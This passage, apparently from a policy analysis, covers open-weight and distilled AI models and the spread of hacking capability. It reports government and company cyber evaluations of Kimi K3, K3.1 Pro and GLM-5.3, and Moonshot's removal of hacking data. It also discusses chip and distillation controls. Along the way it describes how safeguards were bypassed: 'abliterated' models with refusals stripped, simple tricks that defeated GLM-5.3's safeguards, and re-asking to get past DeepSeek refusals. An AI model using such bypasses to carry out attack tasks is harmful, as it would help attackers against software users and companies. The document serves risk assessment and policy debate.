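| Model API | Moderate, from quick help and answers to train on | Large if the safeguards fail | Yes, if the provider has any | Yes, except answers already given |
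| Fine-tuning a closed model | Small | Moderate if the provider's checks fail | Partly, since training can weaken them | Yes |
| Distillation | Large if it has a good base model | A narrow skill, copied cheaply | No, the developer has to add its own | No |

### Publishing the weights

A lab can train a model on rented chips and the outputs of American models, then publish the weights. Someone who could never have rented a large cluster or got past Anthropic's checks can then download the model. The US government can still keep the lab from getting more chips, but neither can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Users can run the model on private machines where nobody monitors them, and AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

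People already circulate open-weight models altered to no longer refuse requests, often called "abliterated" models. Tech Against Terrorism found almost no guardrails on them in a pilot test, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center.

Publication changes much less for the Chinese state, which can probably get a Chinese lab's model whether or not the lab publishes it. Limits on chips can slow Chinese labs and therefore the Chinese army, but they protect against small groups only if they delay the day somebody publishes a dangerous model.

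### How far open-weight models lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matches each open-weight model with the first public closed model that scored at least as high on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it has grown daily since because nobody has published a better open-weight model.

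Other comparisons find longer lags. Epoch AI calculated an average lag of four months on its own index for the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they can see, so the private results may be more accurate.

Open models seem to lag closed ones more in hacking than in general ability. AISI compared open models with earlier closed ones on short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks and found that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was the best open model in October.

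| Comparison | What it measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

All these lags start from a closed model's public release. American companies have stronger models they haven't released, so the gap between what they can do internally and what anyone can download is wider. But the public release date is often the relevant one for defenders, because most of them can't use a model before then either.

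### What the government tests found

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 while Moonshot still offered it only as a hosted service. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main tests.

The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code. The model earns points for each stage of an exploit, the last of which is being able to run any program on the target machine. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of 24 percent for GLM-5.2, which had been the best open model in June. The leading American models averaged 76 percent. They reached the final stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never reached it.

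The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself once someone gave it a way in. The simulation had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

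Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. Compared with those public versions, Kimi K3 would have been more helpful to an ordinary customer planning an attack than the scores suggest.

AISI had similar experiences with earlier models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but testers got around this by asking again. Cost was not much of an obstacle either. A long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

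*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, reported that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, about five months after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and was testing its own defenses, so the comparison with Claude deserves more caution than the finding about GLM-5.3.

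Tests from outside Anthropic also found that GLM-5.3 was dangerous, though less reliable than that might suggest. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) tested the model on a task well suited to a small group of attackers. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, the fix can become public before users receive the update, so an attacker can read it to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and a victim would only have to click once.

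### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

Moonshot tried to make its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less dangerous before publishing it. The model is Kimi K3 with much more training, mainly reinforcement learning. As Moonshot increased this training, it noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws. Maier describes how the company traced the improvement to security-related text in its general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

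Moonshot then measured the effect on an internal test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and has three attempts to gain control of the program. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Flaws exploited (percent) |
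|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 |

The removal doubled the share of flaws the model failed to exploit, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the released model kept more than 80 percent of the improvement over Kimi K3. That isn't surprising, since knowing how to repair a program involves knowing a good deal about how to break it. An attacker could also fine-tune the model on the kind of material Moonshot removed.

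Still, removing training data has an advantage over training a model to refuse. Stripping out refusals restores an ability the model already has, but a user of Kimi K3.1 Pro has to supply what is missing. Removing data might work better for biological weapons, because a model can probably write good software without knowing how to make a virus more contagious.

Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It says its new Kimi model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This aim limits danger only relative to other models. If the best closed models became twice as dangerous, Moonshot could publish something nearly as dangerous a few months later and still meet it.

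An outside test suggests that Kimi K3.1 Pro kept considerable hacking ability even after Moonshot removed its hacking data. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses than the earlier ones, though neither completed AISI's hardest network. Mythos 5 dates from June, so a model that anyone could download in November matched one of the strongest hacking models of five months before.

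The jump from 33.3 to 90.5 percent also matters for chip controls. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the new model's gains to "substantially larger post-training compute". If much of the hacking skill came from post-training, a lab's chip supply affects how dangerous its models become as well as how often it releases them.

### Do distilled models lose their safeguards?

Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities spread without them. The claim about safeguards is largely true. Distillers usually discard refusals because they teach the student model nothing useful, and they can't copy the filters the provider runs on requests.

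A lab that trains a student model through distillation can still add its own safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering the requests that reach its API. Moonshot's data removal shows that a lab accused of distillation can make some effort on safety. The weak safeguards on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are therefore better evidence of their developers' choices than of the effects of distillation.

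Publishing a model's weights also makes much of this dispute irrelevant, because users can then undo refusal training whether the developer distilled the model or trained it entirely on human text. A distilled model kept behind a well-guarded API may be safer than an original model that anyone can alter.

Anthropic's argument about the abilities themselves is stronger. If distillation makes a model more capable in general, somebody may publish a dangerous one sooner. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that hacking may be a partial exception. Claude's filters block advanced requests about attacks, so a lab that collects Claude's answers gets few examples of advanced attacks. This would explain why Kimi K3 came close to American models on general tests but fell far behind on exploits.

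The explanation is plausible, but the protection didn't last long. Three months later, K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot's own test had more than doubled, apparently because of further reinforcement learning. Blocking dangerous questions also doesn't make the remaining answers harmless. Kaunismaa and colleagues found in early 2026 that a safeguarded model's outputs can still increase another model's harmful abilities.

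### What a delay of months is worth

Controls on chips and distillation can't permanently stop an ability from spreading, so their value is in delaying it. Moonshot expects to take up to six months longer between major models if it loses its overseas chips, and safeguards against distillation may have delayed Z.AI by about one month. But delaying a Chinese lab doesn't necessarily delay everyone who wants an open-weight model, because American companies publish weights too.

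On 1 December, Amazon published Ergo, now the best American open-weight model. Two days later, Raschka put it 177 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Without Chinese open models, the public would have been at most 84 days further behind on that measure. This difference reflects general ability on one index on one date, and it would have been larger a week earlier, before Ergo came out. American open models might also be weaker without Chinese ones to learn from. Even so, a policy that affects only Chinese labs can't keep an ability from the public for long while American companies keep publishing open models.

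How much a three-month delay helps depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose a closed model finds 600 flaws in a widely used program, and attackers will have a comparable model in three months. If the developers fix 100 flaws a month, 300 will remain when attackers get that model, and another three months would be enough to fix the rest. If they fix only 20 a month, the extra three months would reduce the number from 540 to 480. Anthropic's selected partners found more than 10,000 flaws with Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar, so finding flaws is no longer what slows defenders down.

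In October 2026, a wave of disclosures of serious flaws became known as "Black October". In response, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his views on open models in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He cites a report that emergency security teams were strained, which he takes as a sign that the system is working. The strain also suggests that a few months of delay are valuable now, because the teams that would use the time are already overloaded. But Lee's Firefox result shows that delay helps only so much, because every published fix can guide an attacker until users install it. A software company that ships updates in days rather than weeks may therefore gain more than it would from a later Kimi release.

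A delay of a few months helps much less against biological weapons, because building disease surveillance, screening DNA orders in every country and preparing vaccines all take years. For biological risk, what developers leave out of published models therefore matters more than when they publish them.

Slowing the spread also has drawbacks. Just Security, which favors sanctions on distillers, says Beijing might retaliate by restricting critical minerals, and the United States has little capacity to refine heavy rare earths. It also recommends exempting AI safety talks from any blacklisting of Chinese labs, so that American experts can still talk to the researchers they most need to reach.

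Losing that cooperation could be a serious setback, because Chinese companies and their government decide whether to publish a Chinese model's weights. Beijing has its own reasons to be careful. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws, citing the danger to critical infrastructure. If it applied such rules to open weights, it could stop a release outright, which no American limit on chips can do.

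There is little evidence on how much the controls harm cooperation. Moonshot removed its hacking data three months after the White House accused it of using banned chips. American pressure didn't prevent that step, and fear of further penalties may have encouraged it. Anthropic's hope of negotiating from strength could still fail if Beijing concludes that safety talks are another way to hold China back.

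One modest form of cooperation would be to test models before their weights are released. Moonshot first offered both Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro through its own service, and scheduled the release of the weights for 11 or 12 days later. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before its weights were due. They had time for only a selection of tests, and if they had found something alarming, they could only have asked Moonshot to wait.
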